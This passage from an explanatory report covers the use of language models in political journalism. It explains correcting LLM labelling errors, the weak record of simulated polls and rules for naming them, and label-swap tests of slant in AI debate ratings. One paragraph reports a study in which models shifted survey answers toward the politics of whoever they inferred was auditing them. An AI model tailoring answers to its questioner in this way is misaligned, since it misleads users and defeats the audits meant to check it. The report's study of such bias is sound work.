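The newsroom used one model and one prompt, and another reasonable choice of either might have produced a different gap. Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where such a choice leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They ran 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies through 18 models, with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with LLM labels.

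GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26 percent of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. Averaging the two error rates, 26 and 36 percent, gives the study's main result, that even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. The smallest models did so about half the time.

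Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A reader who saw only the chosen combination would find nothing suspicious.

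The 31 percent is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. The newest models in the study are more than a year old, and more capable models had lower error rates, although the gains shrank as models grew. The study also counts a conclusion as wrong if a result crosses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so a small change can be enough when the result is borderline. Errors were most common near that threshold but remained frequent far from it.

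High agreement among human coders did not predict a lower risk. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that LLMs match people best where people agree with one another. But Nakamura and colleagues counted matching labels, while Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed and then checked the conclusions that researchers would draw from the labels. A model can match people on most texts and still produce a false gap between parties if its mistakes fall mainly on one party, as in the advert example.

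Both teams found that prompting techniques help little. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, a prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation the team could explain. Nakamura and colleagues found that clear classification rules mattered much more than techniques such as assigning the model a role. So the reason to try several prompts is to find out how much the answer depends on the prompt.

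The newsroom might choose three models and five prompts by their accuracy on the pilot adverts, before anyone looks at the party totals. It would then calculate the gap with each of the 15 combinations and publish every result. Baumann and colleagues also want researchers to register their choices publicly before the analysis. If the gap ranges from 1 to 14 points, the newsroom cannot say that party A attacks more by ten points. Fifteen similar gaps would be better evidence but not proof, because different models can share the same bias. The newsroom can use the coders' sample to correct for that bias.

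### Correcting the shares

The share of adverts that the model labels as attacks is made up of the real attacks it finds and the harmless adverts it mislabels.

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share for party A is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.20 ÷ 0.70, which is 28.6 percent. For party B, it is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.25 ÷ 0.85, which is 29.4 percent. After the correction, party A's ten-point lead is gone and party B is slightly ahead.

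The correction works only because the newsroom measured the errors for each party separately. If it had pooled the sample, it would have found a specificity of 0.87 for both parties. The formula would then have given 35 percent for party A and 22 percent for party B, widening the false gap from 10 points to 13.

The error rates are estimated from a sample, so the corrected shares have a margin of error even though the model labelled every advert. With 690 adverts in the sample, the 95 percent margin for the gap between the parties is about 6 points either way. The true gap could be anything from 7 points more attacks by party B to 6 points more by party A, which rules out the original ten-point gap. With a sample one-fifth as large, about 138 adverts, the margin grows to about 14 points, and the newsroom could no longer rule out a ten-point gap even with the same corrected shares. The specificity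 for party A would then depend on only 50 harmless adverts, so one different decision by the coders would move party A's corrected share by about two points.

### Corrections that also work for regressions

The formula corrects a simple share. Researchers who want to know whether attacks become more common as spending rises, allowing for party and date, need a regression, and mistakes in the labels can distort it in ways that are harder to see. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression with labels that were 90 percent accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 40 times in 100, instead of 95.

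Their remedy is design-based supervised learning. It gives every text an adjusted label:

adjusted label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ probability of selection

The second part applies only to texts that people coded, so for every other text the adjusted label is the prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction is the LLM's own label, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for anything else. In the full version, a second statistical model, trained on the human-coded texts, predicts the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text.

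The newsroom drew 690 of 10,000 adverts, so each had a 6.9 percent chance of selection, and each correction counts about 14.5 times to represent similar mistakes among the unchecked adverts. If the model labelled an advert an attack and the coders did not, its adjusted label is 1 − 14.5, or −13.5. That number is meaningless for a single advert, but in an average or a regression it offsets false alarms among the unchecked adverts. The method gives valid results in large samples however biased the LLM is, provided the researchers know each text's chance of selection and no text had a chance of zero. A set of adverts that reporters remembered would not meet this condition, which is another reason to draw the sample at random.

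Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, follows the same logic and also covers averages and regressions. To estimate a share, it subtracts the model's average error in the human-coded sample from the model's figure for all the texts. In party A's 350 sampled texts, the model counted 140 attacks and the coders counted 100, so the model was 11.4 points too high. Subtracting that from the model's 40 percent for party A gives 28.6 percent. For party B, the model was too high by 2 out of 340, or 0.6 points, which gives 29.4 percent. Both estimates match the earlier results.

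Both methods have the advantage of using the model's labels as well as the coders'. In the advert example, the benefit is modest. The coders' 690 labels alone would give a margin of about 6.8 points for the gap between the parties, and prediction-powered inference would cut it to about 5. Without the model's 10,000 labels, the coders would have to label nearly 600 more adverts by hand to do as well on this question. A more accurate model would reduce the margin further.

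Baumann and colleagues also found that design-based supervised learning and a similar method greatly reduced false differences but missed many more real ones. The rate of missed differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than in analyses that mixed human and LLM labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, researchers reached a wrong conclusion about 20 percent of the time, which was better on average than any method that used an LLM. Even with 100 human labels, the rate of false differences was only around 10 percent, partly because such a small sample seldom shows a significant difference. A newsroom should usually accept missing more real differences to avoid reporting false ones, since wrongly accusing one party of running a dirtier campaign does more harm than overlooking a small difference. If it only wants to compare the parties, it should first consider having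 people code a larger sample without the model.

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with human labels that contain errors. Nakamura and colleagues address texts that have no single right label. They suggest calculating the share of attacks twice, first counting every ambiguous text as a non-attack and then as an attack. If 250 of 1,000 adverts are clearly attacks and another 80 are ambiguous, the share is between 25 and 33 percent. To avoid reading every text, they use disagreement among several LLMs to estimate how many texts are ambiguous, and check that estimate on a random subset.

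### Reporting the result

Nakamura and colleagues want researchers to publish the codebook along with the agreement among people, among models, and between people and models. Baumann and colleagues also want researchers to report every model, version, prompt and setting they tried, and how they chose among them. For the adverts, readers would also need the sample size, how the sample was drawn, the error rates for each party, and both the raw and the corrected shares, so that they could repeat the arithmetic. The newsroom would report that about 29 percent of each party's adverts were attacks and that the sample shows no clear difference between the parties.

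### A shorter routine for reporters

Few reporters on a deadline can spend 23 hours coding adverts. *Guia IA + Eleições*, published by the Brazilian organisations Redes Cordiais and ITS Rio for journalists covering the October 2026 elections, describes a quicker way to analyse candidates' programmes. Candidates file these long documents with the electoral court, and few people read them in full. The guide suggests giving an LLM the official PDFs and asking it to extract the proposals on topics such as security, health and climate into a table that compares the candidates. Reporters can also ask which topics a programme leaves out, then ask the candidate about them. If a candidate has already held office, reporters can compare the new promises with earlier programmes, bills and votes.

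The guide recommends that reporters ask the model for the exact wording of each proposal with its page number, run the same analysis more than once to look for inconsistencies, and avoid vague prompts, which can produce fabricated material.

The first precaution is the most useful, because a reporter can look up a quotation in seconds and easily catch an invented proposal. In the terms used for the adverts, quotations let the reporter check precision but not recall, since a proposal that the model missed has no quotation to look up. The question about missing topics is therefore the riskiest. A newspaper could report that a candidate has no climate policy when the policy is on page 84. Running the analysis again may catch an occasional omission, but not one that the model makes every time. Before reporting that a topic is missing, a reporter should search the PDF for related words and read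 the likely chapters. If there are only a few candidates, someone should also read at least one programme in full and compare it with the model's table.

The guide also suggests using AI to classify candidates' social media posts by topic and tone, and to track changes over time. A reporter may have thousands of posts, too many to check every label, so the full procedure applies. The guide warns that LLMs are trained mostly on English text and have little information about local Brazilian politics, which is another reason to test the model on a random sample of posts in Portuguese.

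## Testing and naming simulated polls

If a newsroom doubts an AI label on an advert, someone can watch the advert, but a simulated voter's answers can only be checked against what real voters say or do. Analysts often run a simulation to save the cost of asking real voters. Testing the method requires an election or a large survey for comparison, and several tests came out within weeks of one another in the autumn of 2026. The simulations did poorly, though in one test ordinary polls did only somewhat better. By then pollsters were also arguing over whether such results should be called polls.

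### From a profile to a percentage

Verasight, an American polling company, has tried several ways of simulating respondents. The recipe in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* is typical:

1. Start with real people. Verasight had interviewed 2,000 American adults and knew their race, age, education, party affiliation and similar traits.
2. Write a persona for each of them, a short description along the lines of "a white man of 35 in Virginia with no college degree".
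3. Send the persona to an LLM with an instruction to answer as that person would.
4. Send the survey question and the possible answers, and record the reply as one respondent's.

The analyst then adds up the replies, giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Some analysts use the model's probabilities for each answer instead of a single reply. Suppose three personas stand for 30, 40 and 30 percent of voters, and the model gives them a 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 probability of voting Democratic. The estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.49, which is reported as 49 percent.

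The profiles need not describe real people. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million cells, each for one combination of traits. They had adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification, so the simulation depended on real votes and interviews from the start.

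Other researchers give the model much more information. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular person, built from a long interview or hundreds of that person's earlier answers. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their personas life stories and memories of important events, and showed some of them news. They then took each persona through stages modelled on research into how people answer survey questions, first to decide whether to vote and then whom to choose.

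### Why 50,000 respondents are no better than 500

A poll's margin of error shrinks as the sample grows:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. At a share of 50 percent, the margin of error is 4.4 points with 500 respondents and 0.4 points with 50,000. The formula assumes that each respondent is a separate random draw from the electorate. Simulated respondents are draws from a model, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the model's output.

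Suppose a candidate's true support is 50 percent, but simulated polls average 55 percent. With 500 simulated respondents, the published range would include the true figure in about 39 of 100 runs. With 50,000, it would almost never do so, because the range would narrow to 55 plus or minus 0.4 while the bias stayed at 5 points. A perfectly random sample of 100 people also has a typical error of 5 points. Real polls fall short of perfect random sampling, so the comparison overstates their accuracy, but it gives an idea of how accurate the 50,000 simulated responses are.

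Verasight found similar limits. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns reported that neither more data nor bigger models helped.

Simulated people also resemble one another too much. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the traits of real respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how they felt about social and political groups. The average answers were close to the real ones, but the answers varied far too little, which makes small differences look significant. If real people's ratings of a party on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30, and the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 10, a 2-point gap between two groups of 500 is well within chance for the real people. For the simulated people, the same gap is more than three standard errors, and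 an analyst would report it as a finding.

### Mixing people and simulations

A hybrid sample combines real and simulated respondents. The survey company Qualtrics began offering both on one platform in March 2026. Whether the mixture helps depends on how the analyst uses the simulated answers.

The crude way to use simulated respondents is to pool them with real ones. Suppose a pollster interviews 600 people and adds 400 simulated respondents with the 5-point bias from above. The pollster can now report a margin of error of 3.1 points instead of 4.0, which makes the poll look more precise. But the poll is less accurate, because the pooled sample has a bias of 2 points (0.4 × 5), which raises its typical error from 2.0 points to 2.5.

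A better way is prediction-powered inference, the method that corrected the newsroom's count of attack adverts, with the 600 interviews in place of the coders' sample. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton, who told Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, that the framework for such combinations was well established, also supplied the phrase in the title. The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual people. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best possible weighting, 600 real interviews are worth about

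600 ÷ (1 − r²)

interviews, where r is the correlation between the predictions and the real answers. If r is 0.8, they are worth 1,667. If r is 0.3, they are worth 659, and the simulation was hardly worth the trouble. The bias drops out in either case, because the real people reveal it. The method therefore does not get around the need for a good human sample, and if the 600 are unrepresentative, the correction will be too.

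### The case for simulation

Companies that make simulated polls promise a lot. Aaru, a New York start-up valued at a billion dollars, describes its data as "exceptionally accurate" and, unlike traditional polling, free of "bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". It also says clients have used its technology to select candidates for office. Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant was building tools for a British mayoral election, told Key that the company could update its model daily and suggest topics to canvassers street by street.

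Price is the least controversial advantage. Ambuj Tewari, a machine learning researcher, writes in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, which the radio station AM 920 The Answer republished, that a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Falling response rates keep raising the cost.

Some academic results are impressive too. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies from 2012 to 2020, and it predicted their votes correctly 90 percent of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes how Park and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins matched the people's answers to a long-running American survey 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a fairer standard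 than perfect accuracy because people don't always give the same answers twice.

*Twin-2K-500* is a dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), these twins predicted 72 percent of held-back answers correctly, which is 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the questions again. But in experiments, where a change of wording or conditions shifts people's answers, the twins reproduced only about half of the effects. High accuracy on individual answers therefore does not guarantee that twins can show a campaign whether a new slogan changes minds.

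Argyle's 90 percent also needs some care. If a persona includes the person's party, and nine in ten partisans vote for their own side, then assuming that all partisans do so gets nine in ten of them right without AI. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that LLMs relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and showed much less sign of using a person's other traits. Most of these tests also ask about elections and surveys that the model may have read about in training, so a good score could come from recall.

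### What happened on new questions

Verasight's four experiments with digital twins give an idea of how much memory matters. Its best-known system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted to win Congress, both questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or more obscure questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

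The 2026 midterms allowed a cleaner test, because nobody could have known the results in advance. Morris and colleagues used GPT-6 to forecast 14 competitive Senate races, fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day, and compared them with polling averages from the day they were fixed. They measured both against the preliminary count on November 5, using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight.

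| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, since the squared error is the square of the lean plus the square of the remaining error. Most of the simulation's disadvantage came from leaning the same way in race after race, as one would expect when a single model generates the responses for every state.

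Verasight sells surveys of real people, so the result suits its business, but it documented its method and disclosed that the polls also had a bad year. A difference of one correctly called winner out of 14 means little. An average of many polls is also hard to beat, because single polls usually miss by more. It seems fair to say that the simulation lost to the polling average, but rash to say that it lost to every poll.

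Jonaitis and colleagues had no such stake, since they were trying to make the method work. Their forecast of the 2026 House elections put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, against 8.7 in the polling average. Adding biographies, memories and news to personas that had only demographic traits moved the estimate in the right direction, but much too far. The 10-point gap is measured against other polls, not the vote. If House polls understated the Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the real miss would be nearer 6 points than 10.

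So two simulations of the same autumn's elections missed in opposite directions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, an earlier study of the 2024 campaign, found that every model overstated Kamala Harris's popularity. Verasight's simulation may have leaned Republican because its personas were adjusted to the 2024 result, which would have kept their preferences fixed while real voters' preferences changed. Its largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, all groups without firm party loyalties. Whatever the cause, an analyst cannot correct the next simulated poll by subtracting a standard "AI lean", because the lean is not consistent across simulations.

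The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against high-quality polls on a wider range of questions, including topical and factual ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues (2026) concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew also has an interest in the outcome because it interviews people for its own surveys, but other researchers have found weak results for particular groups too.

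### Groups are the weakest point

Companies often sell simulation as a cheap way to hear from small groups that a normal poll can't reach in sufficient numbers, but the evidence for it is weakest for those groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading LLMs with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, from health to politics. On average, the models' answers for a group, such as people on low incomes, were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

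A model can correctly rank two groups by their support for a policy and still be less accurate than using the overall average for both. If 55 percent of men and 65 percent of women support a policy, and overall support is 60 percent, the average is off by 5 points for each group. A model that estimates 45 percent for men and 75 percent for women ranks them correctly but is off by 10 points for each.

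Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, found this kind of exaggeration, along with near-unanimous answers on questions where real opinion was divided. Verasight found the reverse in its Senate test, where simulated voters mostly got the direction of the gaps between groups right but made them too small. Ratto found both errors. The models compressed differences on some topics and inflated them on others, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. A pollster who wants to publish a figure for one group would need real answers from that group on that question to know which error to expect, and those answers would make the simulated figure unnecessary.

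### Axios, Aaru and the missing label

In March 2026 the American organisation Heartland Forward published the results of a study it had commissioned from Aaru. Its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, 52.6 percent trust physicians on the subject, and 52.1 percent trust nurses. It uses the word "respondents" throughout. A paragraph at the end explains that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data", but the summary never mentions artificial intelligence.

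According to the summary, 67.7 percent of rural respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. No respondent reported this, because the figure is a model's guess at people's medical histories. Ratto found that LLMs erase real differences between groups in areas including reports of lived experience.

The news site Axios then covered the study as it would any poll, citing the finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The story did not at first say that the respondents were simulated. After critics noticed, Axios disclosed this in an editor's note. The majorities were 2.6 and 2.1 points above 50%, on a question pollsters rarely ask. Verasight found errors several times larger than those margins on such questions, and an error of that size could erase both majorities.

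Some reactions concerned silicon sampling in general. An opinion piece in the *New York Times* described it as "suddenly everywhere". The forecaster Nate Silver argued that a campaign would do better to spend more on finding a representative sample of real voters, since everyone would have the same models and only some would have the data. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls and forecasts elections, published a formal policy the following week. The policy, *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), pointed to another simulated "poll" released within days of the first.

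The document had "poll" in its title but explained the simulation only at the bottom. Axios could have read to the end, but people usually leave out the footnotes when they quote a number. Mistakes in a party's in-house simulated focus group mostly hurt the party itself, whereas here they would have hurt readers. The rules that followed have therefore focused on what simulated polls are called.

### Who may call it a poll

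In June 2026, AAPOR added definitions to its code, including one that defines a respondent as a human being. Under the code, the words "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come primarily from human respondents, and researchers should not use them for data created through AI. Anyone who includes simulated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them as such and describe how they were generated. If the sample mixes human and simulated responses, the researcher must make clear that not all participants were human and give the number of human responses.

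Under these rules, Heartland Forward could have published all of its figures, but not under that title. The code does not ban simulation, and it treats fabrication as a separate offence. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) describes a case in which Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabrication.

The word "primarily" weakens the definition. A pollster could call a sample of 510 people and 490 simulations a poll because more than half of it is human. If the weighting then gives the simulated cases more influence, it isn't clear whether the name still applies. In this case, the duty to publish the human count protects readers more than the definition does, because a careful reader can work out the margin of error for the 510 people alone.

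FiftyPlusOne is stricter and leaves out fully simulated results, hybrid samples and predictions from purely statistical models. Its statistical reason is that averaging works only when pollsters make different mistakes. Polling firms differ in whom they reach and how they ask, so some of their errors cancel. Simulations may use the same few models, public text and earlier polls, so their errors would point the same way and remain in the average. FiftyPlusOne also has no way to decide how much weight its forecasting program should give a simulated result, since weight usually depends on the number of people interviewed. Morris, who co-wrote the Verasight tests, also works on FiftyPlusOne, so the policy and the tests are not fully independent.

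The argument holds for fully simulated results but goes further than it needs to for hybrids. If a hybrid uses its human interviews to correct the model, an outsider with the data could calculate its margin of error. But a site that collects hundreds of polls can rarely tell such a hybrid from one that just adds simulated responses to the human ones, and a simple rule is easier to apply than an audit. A fair compromise would be to count the human part of any hybrid whose makers publish it separately.

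Pew has the simplest rule for its own surveys. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Keeping that promise takes some effort because people can use AI to fill in questionnaires. In an interview with the Pew Research Center, Courtney Kennedy described how someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece, could in theory make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. The same person could make about $22 from Pew's panel, which people cannot sign up for and which sends each member fewer than two surveys a month on average. A pollster who has never checked for bots may have a hybrid sample of human and AI answers without knowing it.

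### Should the name depend on accuracy?

Not everyone accepts that the source of the data should decide whether a result is called a poll. Pollsters already use models to weight their samples and estimate who will turn out, and the Senate polls, which surveyed real people, were off by 6.4 points. If a simulation were more accurate than the polls in several elections in a row, refusing to call it a poll would steer readers towards the less accurate number. Joseph Wright, who co-founded the simulation company Semilattice, told Key that the label "synthetic" was unhelpful because people take it to mean fake. He expects the public to get used to simulated results much as it got used to weather forecasts.

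Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast concerns something that will happen and be counted, such as votes, and it is fine to make one from a model without interviewing anyone. An estimate of what people think today is different because no later count will correct it. Recht finds silicon sampling baffling, but on this view a simulated election forecast is acceptable.

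The objection fails for polls other than election forecasts. Readers need the label on the day of publication, when nobody knows how accurate the result is. For a question like trust in nurses, nobody will find out later either. A good record on elections would not show that a system is accurate on other questions, since Verasight's system was accurate on the two most familiar questions and far off on others.

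Another objection would hold even if simulations became very accurate, which FiftyPlusOne acknowledges in its policy could happen, perhaps soon. It draws on the political scientist Sidney Verba, who thought surveys give everyone an equal chance to be heard, which democracy promises but seldom delivers. A perfect prediction of an election would not make the election unnecessary, because voters are supposed to decide the result. Polls also give people a say, though a weaker one. When a politician says that 79 percent of the public support paid maternity leave, the claim is persuasive partly because people were asked and could have said no. James He, whose start-up Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences, has reservations about using them in campaigns for much the same reason, and says that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy should speak to real people.

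This reply is strongest for polls that use random samples, which give each citizen a known chance of selection, unlike panels of volunteers who answer for gift cards. Random-sample polls are also the expensive kind that simulations threaten to undercut. If cheap simulations replaced them, the simulations would get worse too, because their makers need recent human answers to adjust the personas and catch errors. FiftyPlusOne describes the end point as a feedback loop in which simulations and polls are based on each other and no longer reflect actual opinion.

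Wright's comparison with the weather points to a sensible rule. Meteorologists call the results of their simulations forecasts, use "measurement" only for observations such as thermometer readings, and publish how often their forecasts were right. A newsroom that wants to run a simulated election result can likewise put "simulated forecast" in the headline and the method's past errors beside the number, but it should leave out the margin of 0.4 points.

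## Testing AI ratings of candidates and debates for political slant

Unlike an election forecast, an AI rating of a debater cannot be checked against a later result, so analysts who publish such ratings have to test the process that produces them. Above all, they need to know whether the model has a political slant, meaning that it systematically treats parties, candidates or views differently in ways the facts do not warrant.

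### How a debate becomes a score

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-POTUS Score*, gave LLMs the full transcripts of US presidential debates and had them mark each candidate from 1 (poor) to 5 (strong) on three dimensions:

- how well the candidate's policies suit voters' interests
- how well the candidate's image suits the identity of the voters they are targeting
- how closely the candidate's worldview matches their supporters' ideology.

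The final score is the average of the three marks. For the 2024 debate, GPT-4o gave Kamala Harris 4, 4 and 4 and Donald Trump 3, 5 and 4, a tie at 4.00. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same marks except for a 4 instead of a 5 on Trump's image, so Harris won by 4.00 to 3.67.

Liu and colleagues presented the score as a tool that would let citizens judge debates without relying on possibly biased media, and called LLMs "unburdened by emotional or partisan attachments". They did not test that claim, and they did not swap the candidates' parties to see whether the scores changed. They acknowledged that models may inherit biases from their training data, and left a comparison with human experts to future work.

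Their own results show why they should have tested for slant. They published scores from two models for one debate in each election from 2012 to 2024, eight comparisons in all. The Democrat scored higher in six and tied in two, with an average lead of 0.31 points. The scores alone don't show whether the models have a slant, the Democrats debated better, or the scoring dimensions suit the way Democrats argue.

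The dimensions also measure something other than debating skill. A candidate who pleases loyal supporters but dodges every question could get top scores for image and ideology. The headline "AI says Harris won" would therefore be misleading even if the model had no slant.

In 2023, Jenny, Billeter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score debate excerpts on traits such as clarity and confidence for *Navigating the Ocean of Biases*. They warned that a raw gap between the parties' scores can overstate bias, because party correlates with other factors that affect scores. They also found that scores influenced one another when a prompt asked for several traits, so they asked about one speaker and one trait at a time.

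### The label-swap test

If a newsroom wants an AI to score a debate on a ten-point scale, an analyst can check whether party affects the scores by keeping the candidates' words the same and changing their party labels.

1. Pick 100 answers at random, 50 from each candidate. Replace names with placeholders, and cut phrases that reveal the speaker, such as "when I was governor".
2. Fix the model version and the prompt, and decide how large a shift would rule out publication.
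3. Score every answer twice, each time in a new session. One prompt says that the speaker belongs to party A, the other that the speaker belongs to party B. Everything else stays identical.
4. For each answer, subtract the party B score from the party A score, and average the 100 differences.
5. Score the answers again with the labels unchanged, to see how much the scores move by chance.

The order of subtraction in step 4 matters. If the newsroom always subtracted the original score from the swapped one, a model that favoured party A would produce negative differences for A's answers and positive differences for B's, and these would cancel to an average of zero.

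Suppose the 100 differences average 0.4 points in favour of the party A label, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 ÷ √100, or 0.15, and the 95 percent interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.1 to 0.7. The interval excludes zero, so the label probably raises scores, though the true effect could be slight or substantial.

The average scores show what that does to the verdict.

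| | Labelled party A | Labelled party B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by party A's candidate | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Answers by party B's candidate | 6.5 | 6.1 |

With the true labels, party A's candidate leads 6.6 to 6.1. With the labels swapped, party B's candidate, now labeled as party A's, leads 6.5 to 6.2. Averaging each candidate's two scores cancels the label's effect and gives 6.4 to 6.3, so the label accounts for 0.4 of the original 0.5-point lead. The newsroom should call the debate even or publish no score.

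With a hundred answers, the newsroom can detect only a fairly large slant. To measure the shift to within 0.1 points, it would need about 860 answers, more than a debate contains, so it would have to use several debates.

Some tools ask the model to compare two answers side by side instead of scoring them separately. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adapts the test for these tools by running every pair with the labels one way and with them swapped, keeping the wording and punctuation identical.

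### A label swap with Spanish party leaders

Before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, Yeste, Greco and colleagues ran a much larger swap, reported in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026). They collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of the centre-left PSOE, the centre-right PP and the radical-right VOX. They removed the names and had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, judge the posts while playing 791 invented voters. Each post appeared in four versions, one with no author and one under each leader's name.

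On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming either Pedro Sánchez of PSOE or Alberto Núñez Feijóo of PP lowered simulated voters' support for the same post by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal of VOX lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing simulated voters penalised Sánchez least and right-wing ones penalised Feijóo least, although the prompt did not include the voters' politics.

In a tool for rating candidates, the extra penalty for Abascal would count as a slant. But here the model was imitating voters, with some success. Its left, centre and right personas ranked the three leaders in the same order as real respondents in 48 surveys by Spain's public polling institute. The match was best for surveys up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, and weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025.

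The penalty runs in the same direction outside Spain. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found a systematic bias against right-conservative parties, which persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. The Austrian manifesto experiment showed that party names also change the labels AI assigns to political texts.

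Yeste and colleagues found that some texts are implausible under another politician's name, a problem that any debate test will share. For example, a post that speaks for the government fits only Sánchez. A keyword rule flagged 46 percent of the posts as implausible under at least one leader's name. A model may rate such a text lower because of the mismatch rather than political slant. The remedy is to report the shift in ratings separately for answers that either candidate could have given.

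### Verdicts that depend on the user and the date

A swap test covers one prompt on one day, but *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. It used 573 questions, each asked in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts.

Some versions of the questions began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between these lists. Every model's answers changed. In the main comparison, Gemini models changed most, followed by Claude and then GPT. Questions about the candidates, campaign events and the importance of the election were most affected. The distances do not show whom a change favoured. Still, two voters who mention their politics before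 asking a chatbot who won a debate may get different verdicts, which weakens the case for using the chatbot as an independent judge.

Answers also shifted over time. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on October 2, when OpenAI pointed the general model name to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models shifted on September 3 for no reason the team could identify. Answers fluctuated even when models had no internet access and ran at a temperature of zero. If a candidate's rating rose from 6.1 in a September debate to 6.5 in an October one, the increase might therefore have come from a change in the model. Scoring the September debate again in October would show how much of the increase came from the model.

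Cen and colleagues also asked models which candidate best fitted various adjectives. The models most often linked Trump to "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". GPT models declined such questions most often and Gemini models least. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but analysts should still count refusals for each candidate. If a model declines to score one candidate's weak answers but scores the other's, the averages will favour the first candidate.

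The way an auditor introduces a test can change a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put survey questions to models under different introductions. When the questioner claimed to work for the conservative Heritage Foundation, answers moved well away from the default and toward Republican opinion. When the questioner claimed to work for the liberal Center for American Progress, answers were nearly the same as those given to an unspecified academic. Part of the slant that audits measure may therefore come from models adjusting their answers to the kind of person who usually runs audits. A newsroom should test the exact prompt it will use for the published rating, without mentioning bias or research.

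### What a moderate average can hide

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the scales political scientists use for people. The models voted on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters.

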